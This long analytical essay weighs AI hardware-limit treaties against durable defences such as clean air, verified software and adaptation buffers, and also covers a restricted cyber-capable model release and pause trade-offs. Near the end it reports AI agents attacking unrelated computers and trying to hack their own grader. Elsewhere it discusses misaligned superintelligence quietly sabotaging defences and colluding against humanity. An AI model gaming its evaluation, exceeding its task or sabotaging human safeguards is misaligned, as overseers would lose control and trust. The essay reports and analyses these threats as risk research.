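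The second figure is hard to believe. It comes from applying a rule about a tenfold increase in compute four times in a row, and some steps in a training run have to happen in order however many chips a company owns. But even two weeks is alarming, because it might be too short for anyone to notice that something had gone wrong. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

Plan A proposes to make the limits last by letting the United States and China threaten to destroy each other's chips. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one country cheated, the other could shut down the cheater's chips or bomb them.

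Forethought doubts that a country would actually destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China could expect to lose its own, and its economy with them. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s could make up most of the physical economy. Both countries would then fall back on chips they had kept in storage, and China's compute would drop from about half of America's to a tenth. China would therefore be tempted to keep its chips and join the race instead.

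This is a serious weakness because Plan A would require a country to decide within days to wreck its own economy over a violation that might not have harmed anyone yet, whereas nuclear deterrence requires a country to retaliate only after it has been attacked. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could make the decision without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

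Forethought would prefer to start by banning new chips and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. This would leave much less compute available for a race, and governments could allow more chips later but would struggle to dismantle valuable chips that already existed. Forethought acknowledges that better methods are likely to leak to secret projects, so it would favour methods that work only at large scale or only on particular chips, which would make the leaks less useful.

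Such a plan would keep the world calmer if the deal broke down, but the limit would wear off faster because researchers would keep developing the methods that Plan A tries to hold back. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one contributor preferred a similar plan and guessed that heavily restricting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years. The university calculation suggests that this is possible only if having fewer chips slows research by much more than half.

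MIRI's treaty would leave fewer chips and forbidden methods available for a rapid advance in AI than Plan A would. Researchers would not be collecting such methods, and companies that couldn't train better models would have less reason to buy chips. But Scher and colleagues concede that a country that quit the treaty could still advance quickly with the chips it already had. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and their proposal relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to compensate.

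### If frontier models need less compute than people thought

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. This raised the question of whether all these plans have less time than their designers believed.

A limit on individual training runs would wear off sooner if frontier models took less compute than outsiders had thought. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, an ability that took 10^27 operations would come within MIRI's limit of 10^24 in 6.3 years. If it actually took 10^26, that would happen in 4.2 years. The loss may be greater than two years, because if companies used less compute than everyone assumed, better methods must explain more of their past progress, so methods may be improving faster than threefold a year. At sixfold, going from 10^26 to 10^24 would take 2.6 years.

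Kaplan points out that AI research needs far more compute than any single training run, which is the argument against alarm. The 500,000 chips in Plan A's hidden project could perform 10^26 operations in about six days, so the size of a single training run does not limit the project. It is slow because it has few chips for everything else, and Anthropic's figures do not change that.

The disclosure therefore weakens MIRI's thresholds more than Plan A's estimate for hidden projects. It does shorten the time before universities catch up under Plan A, which is the point Alexander raised. If research slows by half and a dangerous AI takes 10^27 operations instead of 10^28, a university catches up after 5.4 years instead of 8.2. Either plan could recover some of the loss by starting sooner or by counting all of an organisation's chips.

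### Extending the limits to consumer devices

A treaty that limits hardware for decades will eventually cover ordinary computers, even if research stops completely. Counting only speed, MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s equals about 67 of today's best gaming cards. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, one gaming card will match that limit after 16 years. Governments would then have to let owners of gaming computers exceed the limit, police those computers, or slow the improvement of consumer chips.

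Chip makers could help enforce limits by registering buyers or by designing cards that block AI training. But training uses much the same arithmetic as graphics and scientific software, so it would be hard to block training without damaging those uses too. Nvidia tried a simpler restriction in 2021, when it made a gaming card mine cryptocurrency at half speed, but within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit. Devices sold before such a rule took effect would also stay in use for years.

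Stopping people from running models they already have would be much more intrusive. A government would need monitoring software on home computers or the right to search them, and other countries would have to do the same. The models would also be hard to find, because anyone can copy the files onto a small disk.

Hardly anyone who proposes hardware limits wants to inspect what people do on their home computers. Buterin would leave those computers alone, as would Sastry and colleagues. Astral Codex Ten warns that completely stopping the spread of dangerous training could require measures that look authoritarian or a general slowdown of economic progress. Plan A is meant to finish before anyone has to consider either. Yudkowsky came closest to supporting inspections when he asked governments to track every graphics processor sold, but tracking sales is much less intrusive than inspecting home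 computers.

Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable". They would rather restrict the work of tens of thousands of researchers than monitor billions of devices. If enough of those researchers, or the AI systems that take over their work, kept finding better methods despite the restrictions, the treaty's designers would have no further measure they find acceptable.

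## Defences that still work when the hardware is everywhere

When a dangerous AI runs on ordinary computers and nobody is willing to police them, people can still protect what an attacker would harm. They can clean the air in buildings, patch software, store masks and practise restarting a power grid, all without a government knowing who owns which chip.

A measure is durable if it would still greatly reduce the harm attackers could do even if they all already had the dangerous ability. Export controls on chips fail this test, because attackers would already have what the controls were meant to withhold. A hospital's backup generator passes, because it keeps the equipment running no matter who attacked the grid or how.

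Many defences only partly work once powerful hardware is widespread. Software that spots AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or files, works until attackers have a model whose emails look human. It helps more to give only a few employees access to sensitive files and to require a colleague to approve each request, because then even a perfect email to most employees won't get the attacker those files.

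### Avoiding, withstanding and recovering from harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, draw nearly the same line. They separate measures that change which AI abilities exist, or who gets them, from "adaptation", which reduces the harm while taking both of those as given. In their account, harm develops in five steps. A developer builds an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Hardware limits act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three:

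- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded.

Suppose a criminal wants to steal weapon designs from an arms manufacturer by phishing. The company can make its employees' contact details hard to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise suspicious emails (defence), and keep false documents among the real ones so that a buyer can't trust what the thief is selling (remedy). For an attack on a power grid, the equivalents would be international agreements to prosecute attackers, faster software repairs, and backup power with drills for restarting the grid.

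Adaptation is not always durable. Bernardi and colleagues list tools that detect AI-generated content among their defences, but these may stop working as AI models improve. Remedies are usually more durable because they address the damage rather than the method of attack. A backup generator, for example, also helps in a storm, so the money is not wasted if the AI attack never comes.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They admit that the cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its harm became widely understood. A society may have a year or two to respond to a risk from AI.

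### Buterin's programme

Buterin's defences against hacking, engineered disease and manipulation each counter a way an AI might take over the world. In *d/acc* he adds physical defences such as solar panels and batteries, which keep a town running when the grid fails.

He illustrates the biological part with a story set in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two pandemics early. When a third virus appears, owners of pocket air testers download an update that recognises it, and clinics expect instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. Most people do nothing and rely on filtered air. About 60% wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

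Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, calls this approach "armor the sheep" and contrasts it with hunting down all the wolves. He distrusts the second approach because it needs a powerful central authority that watches everyone, which a hostile AI or a bad government could take over.

Decentralisation and durability are separate advantages, although Buterin sometimes treats them as one in his programme. A national stockpile of masks is centralised, but it would still work when powerful hardware is everywhere. Some of the measures he favours, such as wastewater monitoring and better ventilation in every school, would be hard to achieve without a government. Spreading defences out prevents an attacker from disabling them all at once, which matters most when the attacker is good at hacking.

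### Slowing an epidemic

Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is above 1, the outbreak grows. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Defences that act independently multiply:

R = R₀ / (a × q × v)

R₀ is the reproduction number with no defences, and a, q and v are the factors by which cleaner air, quarantine and stronger immunity cut transmission. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, prompt testing and quarantine another 3-fold, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs another 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R₀ of about 12 to 18, so a cut of that size would just about stop it from spreading.

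For an engineered disease with an R₀ of 6, the guesses work out like this:

| Defences | R | New cases five generations after 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 777,600 |
| Cleaner air | 1.5 | 760 |
| Cleaner air and quarantine | 0.5 | 3 |
| All three | 0.33 | fewer than 1 |

The table assumes that the defences cover everyone, everywhere. If each covered only half of all transmission, because people also infect each other in unequipped homes and buses, cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6, quarantine by 1.5 and immunity by 1.2. The combined reduction would fall from 18-fold to 2.9-fold, and the disease would keep spreading with an R of about 2. Each defence would have to cover about three quarters of transmission to bring R below 1. Buterin's programme therefore depends at least as much on how many buildings have filters as on how good the filters are.

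The few available measurements suggest that disinfecting air can prevent infections, but that it needs to cover enough of the places where people infect each other. Starting in 1937, William Wells and his colleagues installed ultraviolet lamps in classrooms near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of the children without immunity caught it in rooms with lamps, compared with about 54% in rooms without. Later trials elsewhere found little benefit, probably because the children also infected each other outside the classroom, such as on school buses. In a more recent experiment in Lima, researchers piped air from a hospital ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals caught tuberculosis from untreated air, compared with about 10% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward.

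Both results are close to Buterin's factor of four, but they come from single rooms, not whole cities. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the American government to fund large trials of newer methods, including glycol vapour and far-UVC, ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates skin. Such trials would be well worth their cost, because the argument for clean air depends on a number that nobody has measured at scale.

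Early detection helps because outbreaks grow exponentially. If each case infects six other people and each generation takes five days, finding the disease ten days earlier means acting when there are 36 times fewer new cases. Ordinary PCR tests can't find a new pathogen, because they copy only genetic sequences the laboratory already knows to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal something unfamiliar in sewage or in swabs from travellers. Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year on adding it to existing American monitoring. Such monitoring matters most against a disease designed to spread for weeks before anyone feels ill, since doctors would notice it too late.

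Vaccines arrive last, and how much they help depends on how far the disease has spread by then. Britain authorised a Covid vaccine in December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome was published, and an international programme now aims to cut that to 100. Suppose health officials find an outbreak when it is causing 1,000 new cases per generation. If other defences hold R to 1.1, it will be causing 6,700 per generation after 100 days and 490,000 after 326. If R is 1.5, it will be causing 3.3 million per generation after 100 days, and will have spread through the population long before day 326. Clean air and fast vaccines therefore each help much more when the other is in place.

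A vaccine is also less durable than a filter or an ultraviolet lamp, which works on nearly any airborne germ. The first Covid vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in the largest trials but worked less well against later variants, and an attacker with a good design tool could look for such a variant on purpose. The durable medical defences are therefore the ability to make new vaccines quickly and drugs that work against many viruses.

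### Proofs, walls and patches

Most attacks on software exploit mistakes in the code, so the most durable defence is to make sure the mistakes aren't there. Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs, but formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a written specification on every possible input. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote it, human or AI. If the proof rules out a kind of flaw, even a cleverer attacker gains nothing by searching for it.

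The obstacle has been the labour required. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of a web browser, would take about 46,000 person-years. AI should greatly reduce this labour by writing the proofs, which a computer can then check.

A proof still shows only that a program meets its specification. A bank can prove that its program transfers exactly the sum a customer requests, but a swindler can still persuade the customer to request a transfer. Buterin accepts this limit but thinks it matters little when people can easily state what they want, such as that no attacker can take full control of a life-support machine. He adds that the hardware running the program needs verifying too.

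Rewriting code in a memory-safe language is a cheaper step in the same direction. In older languages such as C, a programming mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not access, and attackers use this to take control. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of their serious flaws to such mistakes. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause these errors. Google reported that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in safer languages. Fist and colleagues propose using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust.

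Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a flaw that remains. A browser, for example, runs each website inside a sandbox, a compartment with very few permissions, so an attacker who breaks into one must find another flaw to get out. Adding more barriers of ordinary quality is a stopgap, however, because better AI could make each one easier to breach. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaching each of three barriers, the whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries, but if better AI raises that chance to 90%, it succeeds 73% of the time.

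Isolation is a durable defence when the code that enforces it has been verified. It also makes verification practical, because a small amount of verified code can contain a large amount of untrustworthy code. In a project run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, professional hackers started with full control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer. They could not reach the flight controls, which seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, kept separate.

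Most software will have neither proofs nor verified walls for years, so its owners must rely on patches. Buterin expects that once good bug-finding AI is available to everyone, developers will run it on each new version and remove the flaws before attackers see the code. His evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, based on figures he had an AI research tool compile, and he admits he is more optimistic than most security experts. His argument seems sound for new software whose makers care about security, but it is much weaker for code already running on systems that nobody maintains.

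### Resisting manipulation

Buterin would give people their own AI assistants to protect them from AI that persuades or deceives. These assistants would run on the user's device and serve the user's interests. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. He also wants a less centralised internet, so that no one can influence everybody through a single platform.

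These defences are less certain to last than a filter or a proof. An assistant protects its user only if it is not too far behind the persuader, so the danger is relative in the sense used earlier. The market has also been slow to supply such tools. In a discussion that Kokotajlo (2025) opened with *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Yudkowsky asked why, before AI-encouraged delusions became a problem, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. Remedies look more dependable. Bernardi and colleagues point out that several countries, including Germany and Malawi, have rerun flawed elections, and a court can order a rerun whatever caused the flaws.

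### Who pays for defences

Much of the benefit of a defence goes to people who don't pay for it, so too few people pay. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) regards this as an unsolved problem in Buterin's programme. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

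Liability can close part of this gap. Suppose better security would cost a water company $100,000 a year and lower the yearly chance that an AI hijacks its equipment from 3% to 1%. A hijacking would cost the company $1 million and its neighbours $20 million. Without liability, the security saves the company only $20,000 a year on average, so the company won't buy it. If the company must compensate its neighbours, the average saving rises to $420,000 a year, and the security is well worth buying.

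Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, but he also writes in *d/acc* that liability can push "all parts of the world" to adopt defences. These views are compatible if the threat of a lawsuit is temporary but the defences it leads to are lasting. A verified control system keeps working after the law that prompted it has lost its force. As noted earlier, liability for the owners of hijacked equipment need not lose its force at all.

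Liability works badly for catastrophes. If the hijacking could do $10 billion of damage but the company is worth only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so it would spend at most about $1 million a year on security that is worth $200 million a year to everyone. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, but insurers can go bankrupt too, so defences against the worst dangers will probably need public money. Buterin has spent years designing ways to raise and divide such money without a central planner, including one in which AI models propose how to split the funds and human jurors check samples of their work.

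### Adaptation buffers

All of these defences take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains where that time could come from. She was responding to a proposal to prevent dangerous models from ever spreading by guarding chips, model weights and access. She compares this approach to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

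Her alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between the moment when defenders can clearly see that an ability is coming and the moment when anyone can have it. The buffer is long enough if

t_spread − t_warning ≥ t_defence

where t_spread is the date on which the ability becomes widely available, t_warning is the date of the clear warning, and t_defence is the time that the defences take to put in place. Toner would lengthen the buffer from both ends. Companies and governments could delay the spread a little, for instance by holding back open releases of new abilities for a time. Better tests could also bring the warning forward. She thought in 2025 that the warning had already come for help with making known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

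The inequality also shows that buffers are too short for some defences. Open-weight models trail the frontier by well under a year, which is long enough to patch a browser many times but not to fit new ventilation in a country's schools. Slow physical defences therefore have to begin before there is any clear warning, when they are hardest to justify to taxpayers.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

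Anthropic tried to create such a buffer on purpose. On 7 April 2026, it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). It withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model had improved most on simulated multi-stage attacks.

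Finding flaws turned out to be easier than fixing them. The model discovered a flaw that people had missed for 27 years and that could crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed at the time of the announcement.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, shows where the work got stuck. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

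| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Likely to be real and serious, judging by the flaws that people had checked | about 3,900 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

These figures make the programme look slower than it was, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days to respond. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. To repair all 3,900 by mid-November, maintainers would have had to fix about 150 a week, twice the total they had fixed by late May.

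Organisations with paid staff did far better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Business customers using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Too few people were available to check and install repairs, a problem that a better model only partly solves. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes shifting support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users, which seems right.

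The restriction lasted about two months. In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Less than three weeks later it released one, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards it now considered adequate, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported.

Open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguards, took longer. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It turned none of them into full control of the target, while the best closed models did so with about 20. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3, whose weights were out by September, was the first open model to match Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*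 (2026) gives firmer evidence. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and on three new simulated networks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. The buffer before open models matched Mythos Preview therefore lasted about five to seven months.

It is harder to say how much those months achieved. Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had done little visible harm in its first month. Then a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, which some people called Black October, strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert still largely stands by the argument but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit described earlier, for example, an attacker must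 also get people to visit a malicious website.

His evidence doesn't quite support his conclusion. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent five months repairing software with Mythos Preview. The fact that GLM-5.3 did little damage is some evidence that the buffer worked, but not much evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights in April. Nobody can observe that case, so the value of the delay will probably stay uncertain. The delay clearly helped organisations that could install repairs quickly, but it did much less for those that couldn't.

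### The weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption normally holds up better than almost any other defence as computing gets cheaper. A common standard uses keys with 2^128 possible values. Suppose an attacker can already test 10^26 keys a year, one for every operation in a very large training run. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, the attacker would need 110 years to reach the point of being able to try every key in a single year. Cheaper computing therefore hardly matters, but a better mathematical method can break a cipher, and AI is now good at finding such methods.

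On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They wrote that the public faces no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

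This buffer has an advantage over the one for Mythos Preview because the replacement already exists, so defenders need to install one known remedy instead of inventing thousands of separate ones. But a company has less control when it withholds a mathematical idea than when it withholds a model, because anyone who has the same idea knows the attack. Two companies had just found weaknesses independently, and others now know that there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

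If open-weight models lag by their usual four to eight months, they might be able to repeat the discovery between April and August 2027. They could take longer, because the companies used models they had not yet released. A switch by mid-2027 looks roughly fast enough for the two companies. That date is much too early for most banks, hospitals and makers of household devices to meet, since they have the same work to do with fewer engineers.

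For secrets, even a punctual switch may come too late. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for the threat from quantum computers that fits this case as well. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the years needed to change the encryption, and z the years until attackers can break the old kind. There is a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose a clinic sends medical records that must stay private for ten years. It needs two years to switch to stronger encryption, but attackers will be able to break its current encryption in one. Anyone who has recorded the clinic's messages can then read them at least nine years before they stop being sensitive, and no later patch will help. If the weaknesses affect only digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, old messages stay secret and the only danger is new forgeries.

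### Where defences fall short

Some equipment never gets patched. Its maker may have gone out of business, or its owner may not know that it contains a computer. The only durable fix for such a machine is to replace it, but the best remedy is often to disconnect it from the internet or to connect it through a small, well-protected device.

In some fields attack may stay easier than defence. Fist and colleagues argue that biology is one, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment, and AI supplies information much faster than it supplies factories. They acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, studies had not measured a significant benefit from AI to novices trying to make a weapon, though models have improved since. One response is to control access to physical materials, which attackers can't download. Fist and colleagues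 want the law to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request. This passes the durability test as long as attackers can't easily make the DNA themselves and AI can't disguise dangerous sequences from the screening.

Nielsen raises the more basic doubt that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that threaten civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He sees no sensible protection against these except not knowing the recipe, and a programme for building defences offers no way to avoid learning it. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. If they do, hardware limits and secrecy would be worth keeping long after they had become unreliable, because nothing better could replace them.

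Defences also need upkeep, and even one that works against any attacker can still fail if people stop paying for it. Filters clog, lamps burn out and masks expire. The American government did not fully replace the masks it handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic, and it ran short when Covid arrived. Software needs even more attention, because every new version can bring new flaws.

### The objection from superintelligence

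The most serious objection is that none of these defences would stop a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people whose goals conflict with theirs. Toner offers adaptation buffers as an answer to misuse by people and says she is much less hopeful that adapting would work against AI takeover. The durability test is hard to apply here because it concerns a particular ability, and nobody can list the abilities of something much cleverer than its designers.

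Buterin is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI infects nearly everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and then sets them off. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are today. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in people's buildings. The defences would not have to be perfect, because a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

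He names three conditions for this. The AI must not already control the police and armed forces everywhere, be able to hack all the defences at once, or have persuaded people that they need no defence. All three are easier to meet if no single AI is far ahead, so he opposes building one dominant AI in the hope that it turns out well.

Kokotajlo doubts that the second-place AI would be friendly. If the leading systems are all misaligned, they will design the filters and sensors, and they can quietly do it badly. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, who researches AI alignment, added that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any people think to defend against. Lukas Finnveden also warned there that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

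Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of rapid AI progress, was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for the same. If the AI kept missing good ideas, that would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that people would argue over whether the omissions were suspicious or just a difference of opinion, and would fail to act. That failure seems likely in a company that already trusts its AI.

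Kokotajlo's objection is strong against defences that people would build with a superintelligence's help, but weaker against those already in place when one appears. A misaligned AI in 2030 can't secretly sabotage the design of a lamp that engineers tested and installed in 2027, though it could still hack the lamp's controls or choose an attack that lamps don't stop. Buterin concedes that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise.

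The two men disagree less than this exchange suggests. Kokotajlo accepts that defences are more likely to work if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, and Buterin still wants to slow its development, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Buterin adds that much of the technology for securing hardware against hackers would also help inspectors verify such a treaty.

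## When to choose a pause, a defence or both

Air filters, verified software and backup generators can take years to install, while a dangerous AI ability may reach home computers in one or two. A pause in AI development could give defenders more time, but it has drawbacks, and it helps much more against some dangers than others.

### How long people stay unprotected

Start the clock when the ability first appears at the frontier. Defenders need D years to put a defence in place, the ability becomes widely available after L years, and a pause postpones that by P years. The unprotected period is then

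U = D − L − P

or zero if the result is negative.

If a defence takes four years to build and an ability spreads in one, people are unprotected for three years without a pause. A two-year pause cuts this to one year, even though the pause ends long before the defence is ready.

Now suppose the pause stops the danger from seeming urgent, so defenders slow down and D rises to 6. The unprotected period is again 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 years, so the two-year pause has burdened the world without adding any protection.

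That example is more extreme than it looks. If defenders work at a fraction s of their usual speed during the pause, they fall behind by (1 − s)P years, and the formula becomes

U = D − L − sP

where D is the time the defence would have taken without a pause. A rise from four years to six means that s is zero, so nobody did any defensive work for two years. At half speed the pause still shortens the unprotected period by a year. At double speed, defenders would do four years' work in two and finish before the ability spread. On this measure, a pause does harm only if defensive programmes shut down and somebody has to rebuild them.

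This assumes that progress resumes where it stopped. With the overhang estimated earlier, companies could make up about 15 months of progress as soon as a two-year pause ended. An ability due to spread after one year would then spread at the end of year two instead of year three. If defenders had also worked at half speed during the pause, their defence would be ready in year five, leaving people unprotected for three years, the same as with no pause.

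For some dangers nobody knows a defence, so D is undefined and the unprotected period never ends. The pause only delays the start of that period from year one to year three. If each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the two-year pause lowers the total chance from 5.9% to 2% when a four-year defence exists. When none exists, it lowers the chance over the first 50 years from 62.8% to 61.3%. A short pause is therefore nearly useless against these dangers unless somebody uses it to find a defence. The alternative is a limit with no end date.

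The formula treats protection as all or nothing, but defences are installed one building or computer at a time, so the formula works better when applied to one group at a time. For example, a browser maker may need two months to repair a flaw, while a dental practice may never install the update.

### Matching the measure to the danger

The choice depends on where D falls:

| Time the defence needs | What to choose | Example |
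|---|---|---|
| Less than L | Defence alone | Repairing a browser whose maker has paid staff |
| Between L and L + P | Both | Moving a bank to new encryption |
| More than L + P | Both, with work on the defence starting before any clear warning | Cleaning the air in most buildings |
| No defence known | Delay, and research to find a defence | Keeping control of a superintelligence |

Misuse belongs mostly in the first three rows. It grows as an ability spreads, because every new user is a possible attacker. A delay therefore prevents harm in the long run only if people build defences in the meantime.

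Loss of control may arise first in the largest systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

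Hardware limits work best against this danger, at least at first, because few organisations can run the most capable models in large swarms. Patching software would restrict what a rogue system could break into but would not change its goals. The lasting answer is to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

Even that solution would not automatically be durable. If smaller developers can eventually build equally powerful systems, they must use the safe method too, and careless developers may skip it if it is expensive. Time spent making an alignment method cheap and easy to copy is therefore as useful as time spent finding it.

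### When delay itself costs safety

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. According to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a condition and grows for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and arises only once.

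The unprotected period is a state risk, so its length matters a great deal. Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and delaying it makes it safer only if people use the time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines how the date of that step affects the total danger.

Delay reduces safety when it prolongs a danger that the next step would have ended. If a better model could find and repair the flaws in hospital software, holding it back would give criminals longer to exploit those flaws with the open-weight models they already have. A pause can also be dangerous in itself. For example, the even chance that Plan A would collapse or badly weaken within ten years is a risk of roughly 7% a year.

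Let p be the risk of catastrophe from taking the step now, p′ the risk from taking it a year later, and h the risk of a catastrophe during that year of waiting. Another year's wait improves the odds if

(1 − h)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

Suppose the step carries a 20% risk today and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If waiting carries a risk of 0.2% a year, the first year is clearly worthwhile, because it removes two percentage points of step risk and adds about 0.2 points of state risk. Waiting continues to lower the total risk for about 22 years. If waiting carries a risk of 2% a year, it stops lowering the total after two years. If safety work stops during the pause, the step risk never falls and every year of waiting raises the total risk.

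These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they help explain why people who all take the danger seriously can disagree so much about pausing. These people differ on how quickly work lowers p and on how dangerous it is to wait.

### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow down but rejects a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

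Amodei's best argument is that alignment researchers could now make good use of extra time. In his September essay he recalls that the people who proposed a pause in 2023 never had a good answer to what the time would be for. The models of the day could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

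His main speed limit, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, is unlikely to provide that year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are uncertain medians, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

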